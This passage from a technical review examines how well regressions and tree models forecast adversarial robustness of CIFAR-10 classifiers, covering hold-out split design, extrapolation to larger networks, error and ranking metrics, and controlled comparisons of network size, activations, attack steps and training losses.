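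They computed more than 20 measures on each trained network and used the Kendall correlation to compare each measure with the gap. The table shows five of these measures. The input-gradient norm is the average length of the loss gradient with respect to the image. Sharpness is how much the loss rises when someone perturbs the weights in a harmful direction. The third column compares only networks with similar losses on attacked training images.

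| Measure | Gap, all networks | Gap, similar training loss | Test robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on attacked training images | −0.78 | −0.12 | −0.58 |
| Change in output under attack | −0.45 | −0.09 | −0.45 |
| Input-gradient norm | −0.42 | −0.35 | −0.17 |
| Sharpness | −0.07 | −0.12 | 0.18 |
| Number of parameters | −0.03 | −0.23 | 0.02 |

The first measure correlates most strongly with the gap, but this is almost true by definition. A network with a low loss on attacked training images has high robust accuracy on them, and that accuracy is one of the two quantities whose difference is the gap. Among networks with similar losses, the input-gradient norm predicted the gap best. Networks with larger gradients tended to have smaller gaps, and this also held for published networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

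Even this measure was unreliable when only one setting changed. When only the architecture varied, its correlation with the gap averaged −0.36, with a standard deviation of 0.56 across the other settings. The average was −0.40 for batch size and −0.62 for attack steps, with standard deviations of 0.45 and 0.78. Some of the spread for attack steps is unavoidable, because that setting took only two values and the correlation for a single pair can only be +1 or −1. When Kim and colleagues instead held one setting fixed and compared networks across all the others, the average stayed between −0.31 and −0.45. The measure is therefore more useful for ranking a varied collection of networks than for predicting the effect of a particular change to a recipe.

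They also fitted linear regressions to the networks with a fairly low loss on attacked training images (at most 1.5). The one with the input-gradient norm is

$$\text{gap} = 57.32 - 23.87 \times \text{loss} - 514.11 \times \text{gradient norm}$$

An increase of 0.1 in the loss lowers the predicted gap by 2.4 points, and an increase of 0.01 in the gradient norm lowers it by 5.1. In regressions like this, on the loss and one other measure, R² was between 0.86 and 0.91 for the gap and between 0.04 and 0.48 for robust accuracy on test images. With the input-gradient norm as the other measure, R² for robust accuracy was only 0.09.

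Measurements on the finished network explain less than half of the variation in robust accuracy in these regressions, which didn't include the settings as inputs. A regression on the eight settings might well have done better, because extra data, for instance, can improve results on new images without leaving a clear trace in measurements on the training images. The measurements also come too late for a forecast, because they require a trained network.

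### When the measured target moves

A stronger attack lowers the measured robustness of existing networks, so the score that a predictor forecasts can change after someone has fitted the predictor. If all scores fall equally, the ranking stays the same and subtracting a constant corrects the forecasts. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Attack* (2021) describes a case like this, in which the accuracy of four adversarially trained networks was 0.13 to 0.15 points lower under an attack with a learned update rule than under a version of PGD. That difference is too small to matter for most forecasts.

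Other changes are larger and less even. One single-step training method in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* scored 51.31% under 50-step PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack. Pang and colleagues tested ending the attack on a training image early, which lowered accuracy by less than a point under ten-step PGD but by 1.9 to 2.6 points under AutoAttack. A predictor fitted to PGD scores would have underestimated the harm. In Croce and Hein's study, a single component of AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the published one for 45 of 49 defenses.

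Large errors of this kind may be uncommon among well-tested networks. Kim and colleagues measured the generalization gap of 30 RobustBench networks with both ten-step PGD and AutoAttack, and the two results were almost linearly related for 28 of the networks. They used only PGD on their own networks because AutoAttack would have taken at least a year on six GPUs.

A new evaluation can also look for a network's weakest points instead of measuring its average robustness, as Jung and Szyller (2026) do in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*. They pick training images close to the boundary between two classes, replace each label with the likeliest wrong one, and train the network as usual. Then they search for a small perturbation that changes the network's prediction back to the original label. With standard adversarial training and 1% of the labels changed, ordinary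 attacks succeeded on 36.82% of correctly classified images, while the search succeeded on 91.10% of the altered images whose wrong label the network had learned. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the altered images were chosen to be vulnerable and the search pushes them back towards the label that fits the picture. Still, adding the altered images hardly changed robust accuracy, so a forecast of robust accuracy would not reveal this weakness.

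A laboratory that has kept its networks can respond to a stronger attack by retesting them and refitting the predictor, which takes far less compute than retraining the networks. This doesn't work for the audit by Jung and Szyller, because it changes the labels before training begins.

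## Whether a random hold-out tests a forecast

Debenedetti and colleagues test their predictor only on the 96 recipes they held out at random. How much we can conclude from a good result depends on how closely these recipes resemble the 224 used for fitting. When a complete grid is split at random, the two sets are very similar.

### Eleven neighbors

Every recipe in the grid has 11 neighbors that differ from it in exactly one design choice. Three differ in network size, four in the number of attack steps, and one in each of the four choices that have two options. Each neighbor of a held-out recipe has a 224 in 319 chance of being among the fitted recipes, so on average about 7.7 of the 11 were fitted. The chance that none of them were is roughly one in a million.

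Suppose the held-out recipe is the one that scored 59.92%, with WideResNet-70-16, GELU and ten attack steps. About 91% of the time, the fitted recipes include the same recipe with ReLU, the same recipe with seven attack steps, or both. If neither change affects the score much, a predictor could do well just by copying the score of one of those recipes.

The held-out set also contains no new options. The rarest options in the grid are the five settings for the number of attack steps. Each appears in 64 recipes, about 45 of which are in the fitting set.

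Even a very simple formula might therefore pass the test. An additive model gives each option a fixed effect and adds the effects up:

$$\text{forecast} = \mu + a_{\text{size}} + a_{\text{activation}} + a_{\text{loss}} + a_{\text{steps}} + a_{\text{schedule}} + a_{\text{data}}$$

μ is the forecast for one reference recipe, and each a is the change in the forecast when another option replaces the reference one. The model has only 12 numbers to estimate, μ and one effect for each of the 11 alternatives. Letting every pair of choices interact raises the count to 58, and 224 scores are still enough to estimate them all.

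A random hold-out tests only how well the predictor forecasts recipes that lie between those it was fitted to. Good forecasts for the 96 recipes still show that robust accuracy varies regularly across this grid. That was not guaranteed, since Duesterwald and colleagues found a response with several peaks and valleys in small networks.

### When filling gaps is enough

A random hold-out is enough for some users. If a laboratory schedules 320 runs in random order and its budget runs out after 224, the missing runs are a random sample of the plan, just as the held-out runs are in a random split. But if the laboratory trained the small networks first, the missing runs all use large networks, and a random hold-out underestimates the prediction error.

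Gap filling is also valuable when a space is too large to cover. In *Surrogate NAS Benchmarks*, Zela, Siems and colleagues (2020) studied a space of more than 10¹⁸ network architectures. They trained about 60,000 of these on CIFAR-10, without adversarial training, and fitted several regressions to the results. The best gradient-boosted trees reached an R² of 0.89 on a held-out tenth of the architectures.

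Zela and colleagues used the predictor to run search algorithms on forecasts instead of real training. One real search took 115 GPU days, while a simulated one takes seconds. Local search had looked like a poor method for this space, but in the simulations it appeared to become one of the best when run about ten times longer. The team then ran the longer search with real training and confirmed the result.

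A predictor can estimate a configuration's typical score more accurately than a single training run of that configuration does. Zela and colleagues found this with 423,000 architectures, each trained with three random seeds. The score from one seed differed from the average of the other two by 0.45 percentage points on average. A neural network fitted to the same single-seed scores was off by 0.34 points, because it averaged out some of the noise across similar architectures.

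This could be useful for the robustness grid, where every recipe has only one run. However, the neural network needed about 21,500 architectures to beat the single run. Among gradient-boosted trees in the larger space, LightGBM did slightly better than the single run and XGBoost did slightly worse. The grid has only 224 recipes, so the benefit is far from certain.

### Why trees stop at the largest network

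A tree can separate networks by size only at thresholds between two sizes in its data. In the grid, the highest possible threshold is about 225 million parameters, halfway between WideResNet-34-20 (about 185 million) and WideResNet-70-16 (266 million).

Networks with 266 million and 366 million parameters are both above it. If their other settings match, all 50 trees put them in the same group, so they get the same forecast.

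The error can be large, as it is for the best network of Bartoldson and colleagues, which has 366 million parameters and was trained on 500 million images. The predictor's data input only records whether a recipe uses synthetic images, so it has the same value for one million as for 500 million. If the network's SiLU activation is counted as GELU, its inputs differ from those of the recipe above only in size. The forecast would be about 60%, but the network scored 73.71%. Some of this gap may come from differences in code, but a random split of the grid could not have revealed the rest.

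Holding out all the runs with WideResNet-70-16 would reveal part of the problem. The highest threshold would fall to about 115 million parameters, and each forecast for WideResNet-70-16 would equal the forecast for WideResNet-34-20 with otherwise identical settings. The average forecast would be wrong by the larger network's average gain. A regression with a straight line or power law in size would at least continue the trend, though the real trend might change at larger sizes.

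### Holding out whole levels and combinations

The same 320 results allow several harder tests at almost no cost, because refitting 50 small trees takes very little computation.

| Held-out recipes | Fitted | Held out | Situation it imitates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 30% | 224 | 96 | Scattered gaps in a finished sweep |
| All with five attack steps | 256 | 64 | A value between known ones |
| All with ten attack steps | 256 | 64 | A stronger training attack than any tried |
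| All with WideResNet-70-16 | 240 | 80 | A larger network than any tried |
| All with both TRADES and synthetic data | 240 | 80 | A new combination of known options |

Holding out a whole level does not work for choices with only two options. Without any TRADES runs, the loss would be the same in every fitted recipe, and no regression could learn what changing it does. Holding out the combination of TRADES and synthetic data avoids this, because the fitted recipes still include each without the other. The test then shows whether the predictor can forecast how the two work together. An additive model would add their separate effects. In the grid, the loss mattered less once training used synthetic data, so the additive forecast would probably be wrong in a consistent direction.

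A level at the end of a range is usually harder to predict than one in the middle. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) fits formulas to a grid of 650 results from vision-language models, leaving out one model size or one input size at a time. It reports the error for the interior levels separately so that poor predictions at the ends do not distort the comparison. In the robustness grid, two, five and seven attack steps are interior levels, while one and ten are at the ends.

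How far a forecast extends beyond the fitted range also matters. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) fits a formula to language models of six sizes, from 30 million to 3 billion parameters, that can look up text while answering. When the fit left out one size, the average error was between 5.3% and 8.0% for five of the six, including the largest, but 33.4% for the smallest. The next model up has 136 million parameters, so predicting the smallest meant extrapolating down by a factor of more than four.

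The most detailed comparison of splits is in *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* by Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023). They collected 56,143 results from BIG-bench, a large set of tasks for language models, and predicted each score from the model family, the number of parameters, the task and the number of worked examples in the prompt. The table gives R² for different held-out sets.

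| Held-out results | R² |
|---|---|
| Random tenth | above 0.95 |
| Prompts with three examples (fitted on zero to two) | 0.93 |
| Whole model families on whole groups of tasks | 0.86 |
| The largest GPT-3 model | 0.70 |
| The largest PaLM model | 0.15 |

On scores between 0 and 1, the root mean squared error rose from under 0.05 for the random split to 0.27 for the largest PaLM model. Ye and colleagues explain that the random split is easy because a model's score with two examples is not hard to predict when the fitting data include its scores with one and three. The robustness grid has the same neighbor problem. Gradient-boosted trees and a small neural network did about equally well on the random split, but the trees lost more accuracy as the splits became harder.

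Two fixed formulas can also have a similar R² inside the range of their data and differ much more in accuracy outside it. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) compared two scaling laws on 134 language-model training runs: the Chinchilla law of Hoffmann and colleagues, which adds a term for model size to a term for data size, and a new law that lets the two interact. On random held-out runs inside the grid, the Chinchilla law had an R² of 0.992 and an average error of 0.81%, and the new law had an R² of 0.998 and an average error of 0.33%. On runs outside the grid, with both larger models and more data, the average errors were 5.17% and 0.70%, respectively. R² inside the grid alone would have given a developer little reason to prefer either law.

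### Keeping related runs together

Random splits cause a further problem when the data contain groups of closely related runs. Suppose someone repeats the robustness grid with three random seeds per recipe, then splits the 960 runs at random, 70:30. About 91% of the held-out runs would have at least one run of the same recipe in the fitting set, so the predictor could score well by memorizing each recipe's robustness. All runs of a recipe should go on the same side of the split.

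For published networks, the natural group to hold out is the laboratory or the codebase. The failed attempt to reproduce the result of Gowal and colleagues suggests that this split would be hard. All 320 networks came from a single codebase, so their data cannot supply the test. Zela and colleagues ran a similar test on search algorithms. They left out all the architectures that one algorithm had found, refitted the predictor, and found that it still simulated the general behavior of that algorithm's progress well.

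### The same regression inside and beyond its range

A February 2026 study of language models provides the clearest evidence on split design. It predicts a model's final loss from its full training configuration, including the optimizer, learning rate, batch size and weight decay. The training logs come from two open sources, Marin and StepLaw. Marin varies many settings, while StepLaw varies only the learning rate, batch size, model size and data size.

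The easier test holds out whole combinations of model size and data size inside the fitted range. On StepLaw, for example, it leaves out five combinations with all their learning rates and batch sizes. Even this is stricter than a random split of runs. The harder test uses larger models, up to about 1.2 billion parameters, while the models used for fitting have at most 430 million.

The table gives the mean absolute error in the predicted loss (lower is better) for XGBoost, a fine-tuned language model that reads the configuration as text, and the Chinchilla law, which uses only model size and data size.

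| Test | Fine-tuned language model | XGBoost | Chinchilla law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marin, inside the range | 0.0109 | 0.0188 | 0.0566 |
| Marin, larger models | 0.0168 | 0.0325 | 0.0240 |
| StepLaw, inside the range | 0.0097 | 0.0095 | 0.0704 |
| StepLaw, larger models | 0.0223 | 0.0246 | 0.0440 |

On Marin, XGBoost's error was a third of the Chinchilla law's inside the range of the fitted runs, but 35% higher beyond it. A researcher who tested only inside the range would have chosen XGBoost, the worse of the two at forecasting the loss of larger models. On StepLaw, XGBoost beat the Chinchilla law in both tests, perhaps because few settings varied and the fitted runs covered them well.

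In one respect, these results make trees look better than they are. The fine-tuned language model predicts the difference between the loss and the Chinchilla law's forecast, so the law handles the trend with size and the model only has to correct it. When the model had to predict the loss directly, its error on larger Marin models rose from 0.0168 to 0.1503, about nine times as much. Inside the range, the error rose only from 0.0109 to 0.0133, so that easier test would hardly have shown that this design choice mattered.

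XGBoost's error on larger models suggests that it also predicted this difference. Trees fitted to the loss itself would have predicted the same losses for the larger models as for the largest models in the fitting data, so their error would probably have been much closer to 0.15 than to 0.03. If XGBoost did predict the difference, its error of 0.0325 on Marin is the error of the Chinchilla law plus corrections from trees. The law alone had an error of 0.0240, so the corrections would have made its forecasts worse on average.

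The same corrections improved the ranking of runs. On the larger Marin models, the Spearman correlation between forecast and actual loss was 0.77 for the Chinchilla law, 0.92 for XGBoost and 0.93 for the fine-tuned language model. The Chinchilla law gives the same forecast to every run with the same model and data size, so it cannot help a developer choose an optimizer. XGBoost could help with that choice even where its average error was higher than the Chinchilla law's.

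These figures exclude unstable runs and any run whose final loss was more than 0.3 above the best for the same model size and data size. Before training, a developer does not know which recipes will fail in either of these ways.

A robustness predictor could use the same design. A formula like that of Bartoldson and colleagues would forecast the effect of model size, data size and image quality, and trees would adjust its forecast for the loss, activation function and attack steps. Fitting both parts properly would need training runs that vary all of these inputs, which neither study has.

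### Error, ranking and the best recipes

No single number describes a forecast well. Six invented recipes illustrate the problem.

| Recipe | Robust accuracy | Forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 42 | 42.5 | +0.5 |
| B | 47 | 46.5 | −0.5 |
| C | 52 | 52.5 | +0.5 |
| D | 58 | 60 | +2 |
| E | 59 | 59 | 0 |
| F | 60 | 58 | −2 |

R² compares the squared errors with the squared differences from the average score:

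$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y - \hat{y})^2}{\sum (y - \bar{y})^2} = 1 - \frac{8.75}{268} = 0.97$$

The forecast reverses the order of the best three recipes despite its excellent R². R² is high because the scores range from 42% to 60%, and differences between good and bad recipes account for nearly all of that variation. The same forecasts look very different under other measures.

| Measure | Value |
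|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 0.92 points |
| R², all six recipes | 0.97 |
| R², best three recipes | −3 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.77 |
| Kendall correlation | 0.60 |
| Accuracy lost by training the recipe with the highest forecast | 2 points |

The mean absolute error is the easiest to interpret, because it is in percentage points and a developer can compare it with the difference that matters. It should always accompany R², which depends on which recipes someone chose to include. Adding a few very poor recipes to a test set can raise R² without improving any forecast. Removing them can lower it, as the value of −3 for the best three shows. Videau and colleagues report R² only inside their grid because the few runs they have beyond it cover a narrow range, which makes R² unstable.

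Naik, Nguyen and Singh (2026), in *Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry*, show how much a test's results can depend on which runs are chosen. They trained 23,788 small image classifiers and chose many settings near the border between success and failure, because a test with only obvious cases would be too easy. They warn that their error rates apply to this set of runs and not to an ordinary hyperparameter search. Gradient-boosted trees reached an R² of 0.92 to 0.99 on held-out configurations, but they also used measurements from the first five epochs, so they cannot forecast a run before it starts.

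Rank correlation is the better measure when forecasts are used to choose between recipes, because it is unaffected by any shift that changes all scores equally, such as one from a change of codebase. Naik and colleagues found that when they applied a predictor to a different image dataset, its rankings worsened much less than its absolute errors, because the two datasets have different typical accuracies.

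The predictor with the best R² can differ from the one with the best rank correlation. In the large search space of Zela and colleagues, LightGBM had a clearly higher R² than XGBoost (0.89 against 0.83), but their rank correlations were nearly equal at 0.82. Ye and colleagues found that their neural network's R² was at least as high as the trees', but the trees tended to rank results better within each task. The trees made more large errors, which R² penalizes heavily because it squares them.

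Noise also affects rankings, so Zela and colleagues rounded the forecasts to 0.1 percentage points before ranking them. A robustness study would need coarser rounding, because robust accuracy varies by more than 0.1 points between seeds.

The last row of the table shows how much a developer loses by trusting the forecast. Recipe D has the highest forecast but scores two points less than F. A study with a large test set could also report this loss for the best of the five or ten recipes with the highest forecasts, since a laboratory can usually train several candidates.

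### The worst group

The average error can also be low when the forecasts fail in one part of the grid. Suppose the mean absolute error is one point over all the held-out recipes. It could be 0.7 points for seven eighths of them and 3.1 points for the rest. If the rest are the recipes with both WideResNet-70-16 and synthetic data, the predictor is worst where developers most want to use it. A random hold-out of 96 contains only about 12 such recipes, so it is better to repeat the split many times and pool the errors.

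Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, argue that the worst case matters more than the average if a predictor is meant to explain the effect of changing a setting. They tested 24 measures that should indicate how much worse a trained network does on new images than on its training images. They compared pairs of configurations that differed in one hyperparameter, with ten seeds for each configuration, and counted how often a measure predicted the wrong direction of change.

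Some measures did well on average, but each of the 24 had at least one comparison where it predicted the wrong direction for all the seeds. Most measures predicted well when the amount of training data changed, and most failed often when the depth changed. Dziugaite and colleagues removed comparisons where the difference was within the noise, which left 328 of the 4,000 comparisons of width.

The robustness grid suits this test because it contains 1,760 pairs of recipes that differ in one choice. A random 70:30 split puts both members of about 157 of these pairs in the held-out set. For each such pair, one can check whether the predictor forecasts the right direction of change, and report the error rate separately for size, loss, attack steps and the other choices. These separate rates matter to a developer deciding whether to switch to TRADES, because a predictor can forecast scores well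 overall and still be unreliable about one change. However, the grid has a single run per recipe, so the noise filter would have to rely on estimates of seed variation from other studies.

### Simple baselines

An error of one point is impressive only if simpler methods do worse. The simplest baseline forecasts the average score for every recipe. A stronger one averages the scores of the recipe's fitted neighbors, about eight of them in the random split. The additive model with 12 numbers is probably the most informative baseline, because any advantage the trees have over it must come from choices that affect each other or from a better fit to the noise-free pattern.

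Ye and colleagues included an additive baseline, with one effect for each model and one for each task and number of examples. Trees and neural networks beat it by a wide margin, which is good evidence that those scores depend on more than separate effects. Debenedetti and colleagues did not compare their predictor with a baseline. Since their data are public, anyone could fit the additive model to the same 224 recipes. If the additive model predicted the other 96 recipes as well as the trees did, it would be the better tool, since its 12 numbers are far easier to read.

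For larger networks, the baseline should also include a trend with size. Otherwise, tree models might look good only because the baseline cannot extrapolate either. The February 2026 study used the Chinchilla law for this purpose, and it outperformed XGBoost in one of the four comparisons.

### Forecasts made in advance

Even a hard split of existing data is a weaker test than a forecast of runs that nobody has made. Researchers who already know the results can adjust their method until it predicts them, often without intending to. They might try several tree depths, drop an awkward input or choose the split that looks most sensible. Naik and colleagues guard against this by setting aside 20% of the configurations and never using them during development.

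Ye and colleagues measured how much a small leak can matter. Their predictor had an R² of 0.15 on the largest PaLM model when they tuned it without any of that model's results. When they used a tenth of those results for tuning, but not for fitting, R² rose to 0.57.

*Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) acknowledges this limitation. It uses small language models to choose how many times a larger one should repeat its training data, and it labels its checks retrospective because the formula came after the experiments. It scores each choice by its excess loss, which is the loss at the chosen number of repetitions minus the lowest loss among all the numbers tried. For models with 80 million parameters, the choices were the best of those tried in all four cases.

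Two more flexible versions of the formula, fitted to models of 35, 50 and 80 million parameters, predicted that four repetitions would be best at 520 million parameters for all three text collections. The excess losses were 0.07, 1.44 and 1.15. The last two are very large, because the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token, and an excess of 1.44 means a probability about four times lower on (geometric) average. A formula's predictions can therefore be good one step beyond the model sizes it was fitted to and very bad a few steps further.

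The closest thing to an advance test for robustness is the set of new runs that Bartoldson and colleagues trained at sizes their scaling laws recommended. Nobody has published a similar test of the regression on 320 recipes. A laboratory could run one without much difficulty by writing down forecasts for ten recipes outside the grid, for example with three attack steps, a WideResNet of intermediate size or half a million synthetic images, and then training them. At the grid's average of about 31 GPU hours per network, this would take about 310 GPU hours, or about 3% of the time the original grid needed.

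If the laboratory trains only the recipes with the highest forecasts, they will tend to do worse than forecast, because a forecast that is too high can put a recipe at the top of the list, as happened with recipe D in the invented example. Training a few randomly chosen recipes as well would separate this effect from a general tendency to forecast too high.

### Early stopping on test images

The held-out scores may be slightly inflated, because Debenedetti and colleagues decided when to stop each run by running 40-step PGD on a subset of the test images. Some networks may have scored well partly because training stopped when they happened to do well on that subset.

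To estimate this effect roughly, suppose a run has ten equally robust late checkpoints, and any two of them differ on 6% of the images. On a subset of 1,000 images, the highest of the ten scores would exceed their average by about 0.8 points by chance. If AutoAttack then tests the selected checkpoint on all 10,000 images, the inflation falls to about 0.08 points, because selection used only a tenth of them. Selecting on all 10,000 would inflate the score by about 0.27 points.

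Early stopping inflates all 320 scores by a similar amount, and a regression absorbs a constant shift, so most of the inflation would not affect the predictor. The 400-epoch runs have 40 checkpoints to choose from instead of ten, so their scores should be inflated slightly more. The difference is about 0.03 points for the subset of 1,000 images, much less than the variation between seeds.

Early stopping also does not leak held-out recipes' scores to the predictor. It matters a little more for comparisons with other laboratories, because any inflation it causes would also have raised Debenedetti and colleagues' score for Gowal and colleagues' recipe. The real shortfall may therefore be slightly larger than 3.66 points.

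## What controlled comparisons show about each design choice

A predictor can forecast robust accuracy well without showing how changing one design choice would affect it. The most direct way to measure that effect is to train two networks that differ only in that choice. Researchers should check any importance ranking from a fitted predictor against such comparisons. The grid of 320 networks contains many such pairs, but Debenedetti and colleagues show the effects of individual choices only in plots.

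Gowal and colleagues give exact figures for all six choices in their 2020 study of more than 150 networks. Their baseline is a WideResNet-28-10 with ReLU, standard adversarial training, ten attack steps and no weight averaging. Over ten runs it averaged 50.80% robust accuracy with only the CIFAR-10 images and 58.41% with 500,000 extra images. The standard deviations were 0.23 and 0.25 points, so a difference of less than about half a point could be chance. The extra images are web photographs labeled by a classifier, so they are an imperfect substitute for the synthetic images in the grid. The test attack combines parts of AutoAttack with another strong attack and gives nearly the same scores as AutoAttack.

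### Model size

A robust classifier has to give the right label throughout a small region around each image. This takes a more complicated boundary between classes than labeling only the image itself correctly. Mądry and colleagues used this to explain the advantage of larger networks.

Gowal and colleagues trained 12 network sizes with and without extra images. Doubling the width from 10 to 20 raised robust accuracy by an average of 1.3 points without extra images and 1.8 points with them. Going from 28 to 46 layers added 1.2 and 1.0 points. Doubling the width quadruples the number of parameters, while adding the layers multiplies it by only about 1.75, so depth was the more efficient use of parameters. WideResNet-46-15 and WideResNet-28-20 both have about 145 million parameters, so parameter count alone cannot explain why the deeper one scored 0.96 points higher without extra images and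 0.66 points higher with them.

Comparing the smallest and largest networks in the grid under better recipes shows how the benefit of size depends on data. In *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) trained both networks on CIFAR-10 alone, with ordinary random cropping and with CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) added synthetic images.

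| Training images | WideResNet-28-10 | WideResNet-70-16 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random cropping | 54.44% | 57.17% | 2.73 |
| CIFAR-10, CutMix | 57.50% | 60.07% | 2.57 |
| CIFAR-10 and 1 million synthetic | 63.35% | 65.54% | 2.19 |
| CIFAR-10 and 50 million synthetic | 67.17% | 70.69% | 3.52 |

In the last row, the larger network trained for 2,000 epochs and the smaller one for 1,600. This difference probably matters little, because extending the smaller network's training from 1,600 to 2,000 epochs with 20 million synthetic images raised its score by only 0.1 points.

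A million synthetic images therefore did not increase the benefit of a larger network, though 50 million images and long training did. Debenedetti and colleagues found that size matters more with synthetic data, which can be consistent with the million-image result despite the apparent conflict. If the effects of other choices shrink, size explains a larger share of the variation even if its own effect stays the same.

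The benefit of a larger network can also disappear. When Pang and colleagues doubled the width of a WideResNet-34-10 trained with TRADES, AutoAttack accuracy rose from 53.80% to 54.39% with a weight decay of 0.0005, but fell from 51.54% to 50.59% with 0.0002. At a fixed compute budget, a larger network also has to train on fewer images, which is why the smaller network of Bartoldson and colleagues beat a larger one.

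### Activation function

Smooth activation functions avoid the jump in ReLU's gradient at zero. In *Smooth Adversarial Training*, replacing ReLU with a smooth function raised a ResNet-50's robust accuracy on ImageNet from 33.0% to 42.3%.

The effect on CIFAR-10 is much smaller. The table gives the changes that Gowal and colleagues measured when they replaced ReLU in their baseline.

| Replacement for ReLU | Without extra images | With extra images |
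|---|---|---|
| SiLU | +0.60 | +1.13 |
| GELU | −0.14 | +0.96 |
| Softplus | −0.19 | −0.58 |
| ELU | −1.60 | −1.93 |

Smoothness alone is evidently not enough, since softplus is smooth everywhere and did slightly worse than ReLU. Pang and colleagues suggested that functions with negative outputs do worse on CIFAR-10. Their GELU results fit this idea, since GELU lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy under ten-step PGD from 53.58% to 52.21%. But SiLU also has negative outputs and was the best function in the table.

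Network size and the number of attack steps used in training may explain the large gain on ImageNet. Pang and colleagues found that softplus helped a ResNet-18 more than it helped WideResNets, and concluded that smooth functions matter most when a network is small for its task. Gowal and colleagues point out that the ImageNet gains came from training with few attack steps. If the few steps explain the gain, GELU should help more in the grid's recipes with one or two attack steps than in those with ten, which anyone could check with the public data.

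### Attack steps and catastrophic overfitting

The returns from additional attack steps diminish quickly. When Gowal and colleagues used fewer steps, they made each one larger so that the attack could still reach the perturbation limit.

| Attack steps | Without extra images | With extra images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.48% | 41.79% |
| 2 | 47.75% | 53.93% |
| 4 | 47.91% | 55.49% |
| 8 | 50.05% | 57.93% |
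| 10 | 50.80% | 58.41% |
| 16 | 51.31% | 58.87% |

Increasing the number of steps from 10 to 16 adds half a point but takes about 50% more compute per iteration. Reducing it from 10 to 2 cuts compute by more than two-thirds but lowers the score by 3 to 4.5 points.

Adversarial training with a single-step attack can fail completely. *Fast is better than free* (2020) introduced the term catastrophic overfitting for a sudden drop to 0% in accuracy under PGD, even on the training images. This happens because a single-step attack follows the gradient at its starting point, which leads to a damaging perturbation only if the loss is nearly linear within the perturbation limit. Training can produce a network whose loss is so curved that the single step does no harm, while an attack with several steps still succeeds on every image.

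In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), single-step training without early stopping ended at 0.00% robust accuracy in all five runs, while ten-step training averaged 50.48%. Starting the attack from a random perturbation makes this collapse less likely. The paper explains this by showing that a random start shortens the final perturbation on average, which makes the linear approximation more accurate. But at a perturbation limit of 16/255, single-step training with a random start reached only 22.24% robust accuracy, compared with 30.65% for ten-step training.

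A random start may only postpone the collapse. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), it delayed the collapse from about epoch 20 to epoch 70. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) argues that success depends on whether training can recover from a collapse. In its experiments, single-step training without a random start stayed robust as long as a few batches of PGD training followed each collapse. According to *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023), single-step training with a step size of 4/255 avoided the collapse, while larger steps without a random start made it more likely.

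Single-step training is still less robust than ten-step training, even when it avoids the collapse. Pang and colleagues trained a WideResNet-34-10 for 15 epochs with a single-step method and got 44.06% accuracy under AutoAttack. Their standard ten-step training, which ran for 110 epochs, reached 52.19%.

Robustness can therefore drop sharply when the number of steps falls from two to one, which a tree-based predictor can represent with a single split. But whether a single-step run collapses also depends on the step size and the starting perturbation, which are not among the predictor's six inputs. Early stopping hides some collapses by keeping a checkpoint from before the drop. This probably happened in the table's single-step run without extra images, because that network labeled only 70.31% of clean images correctly, about 15 points below the baseline.

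### Robust overfitting

Networks trained with many attack steps can also lose robustness, but more gradually. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) trained a CIFAR-10 network whose test accuracy under ten-step PGD peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then fell to 48.6%. Its robust accuracy on the training images kept rising, and they call this pattern robust overfitting. It also occurred on SVHN, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, where robust accuracy fell by as much as 22.8 points under the usual type of perturbation limit. Wider networks also overfitted, although their peak robust accuracy was higher.

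The simplest remedy is early stopping, which keeps the checkpoint that does best on validation images. For a ResNet-18, a validation set of only 1,000 images was enough to find a checkpoint within 0.2 points of the best one. Rice and colleagues also tried stronger weight decay and two kinds of data augmentation, but none clearly beat early stopping. Only combining early stopping with extra images did, raising the best robust accuracy from 53.3% to 59.8%.

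Robust overfitting affects how to interpret comparisons of loss functions, weight averaging and synthetic data. Two studies' results for the same recipe can differ by eight points if one reports the last checkpoint and the other reports the best.

### Training loss

Early stopping changed the apparent ranking of TRADES and standard adversarial training. Zhang and colleagues had reported 56.6% accuracy under PGD for TRADES, which many researchers took as a large improvement over standard adversarial training. Rice and colleagues found that this result depended on an early checkpoint, and that accuracy fell to 49.4% when they ran the TRADES code to the end. Standard adversarial training reached 57.7% at its best checkpoint, slightly above the 56.6% reported for TRADES.

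That comparison was also flawed, because the TRADES code used a smaller weight decay. Pang and colleagues trained networks with each loss under matching settings and tested them with AutoAttack.

| Network | Weight decay | Standard | TRADES | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10 | 0.0002 | 48.72% | 50.94% | 2.22 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 0.0005 | 52.19% | 53.83% | 1.64 |
| WideResNet-34-20 | 0.0002 | 49.03% | 51.18% | 2.15 |
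| WideResNet-34-20 | 0.0005 | 53.26% | 54.22% | 0.96 |

TRADES is more robust in every matched comparison. But standard training with the larger weight decay is more robust than TRADES with the smaller one, so a comparison that doesn't hold weight decay fixed could reverse the result.

Gowal and colleagues found that TRADES had a similar advantage, 1.11 points without extra images and 1.04 points with them. It also lowered clean accuracy by two to three points. Some of its advantage may come from giving up clean accuracy, which standard adversarial training can also do. When the researchers raised the training perturbation limit from 8/255 to 9.6/255 and left the test unchanged, standard adversarial training without extra images reached 51.81% robust accuracy, close to the 51.91% TRADES reached.

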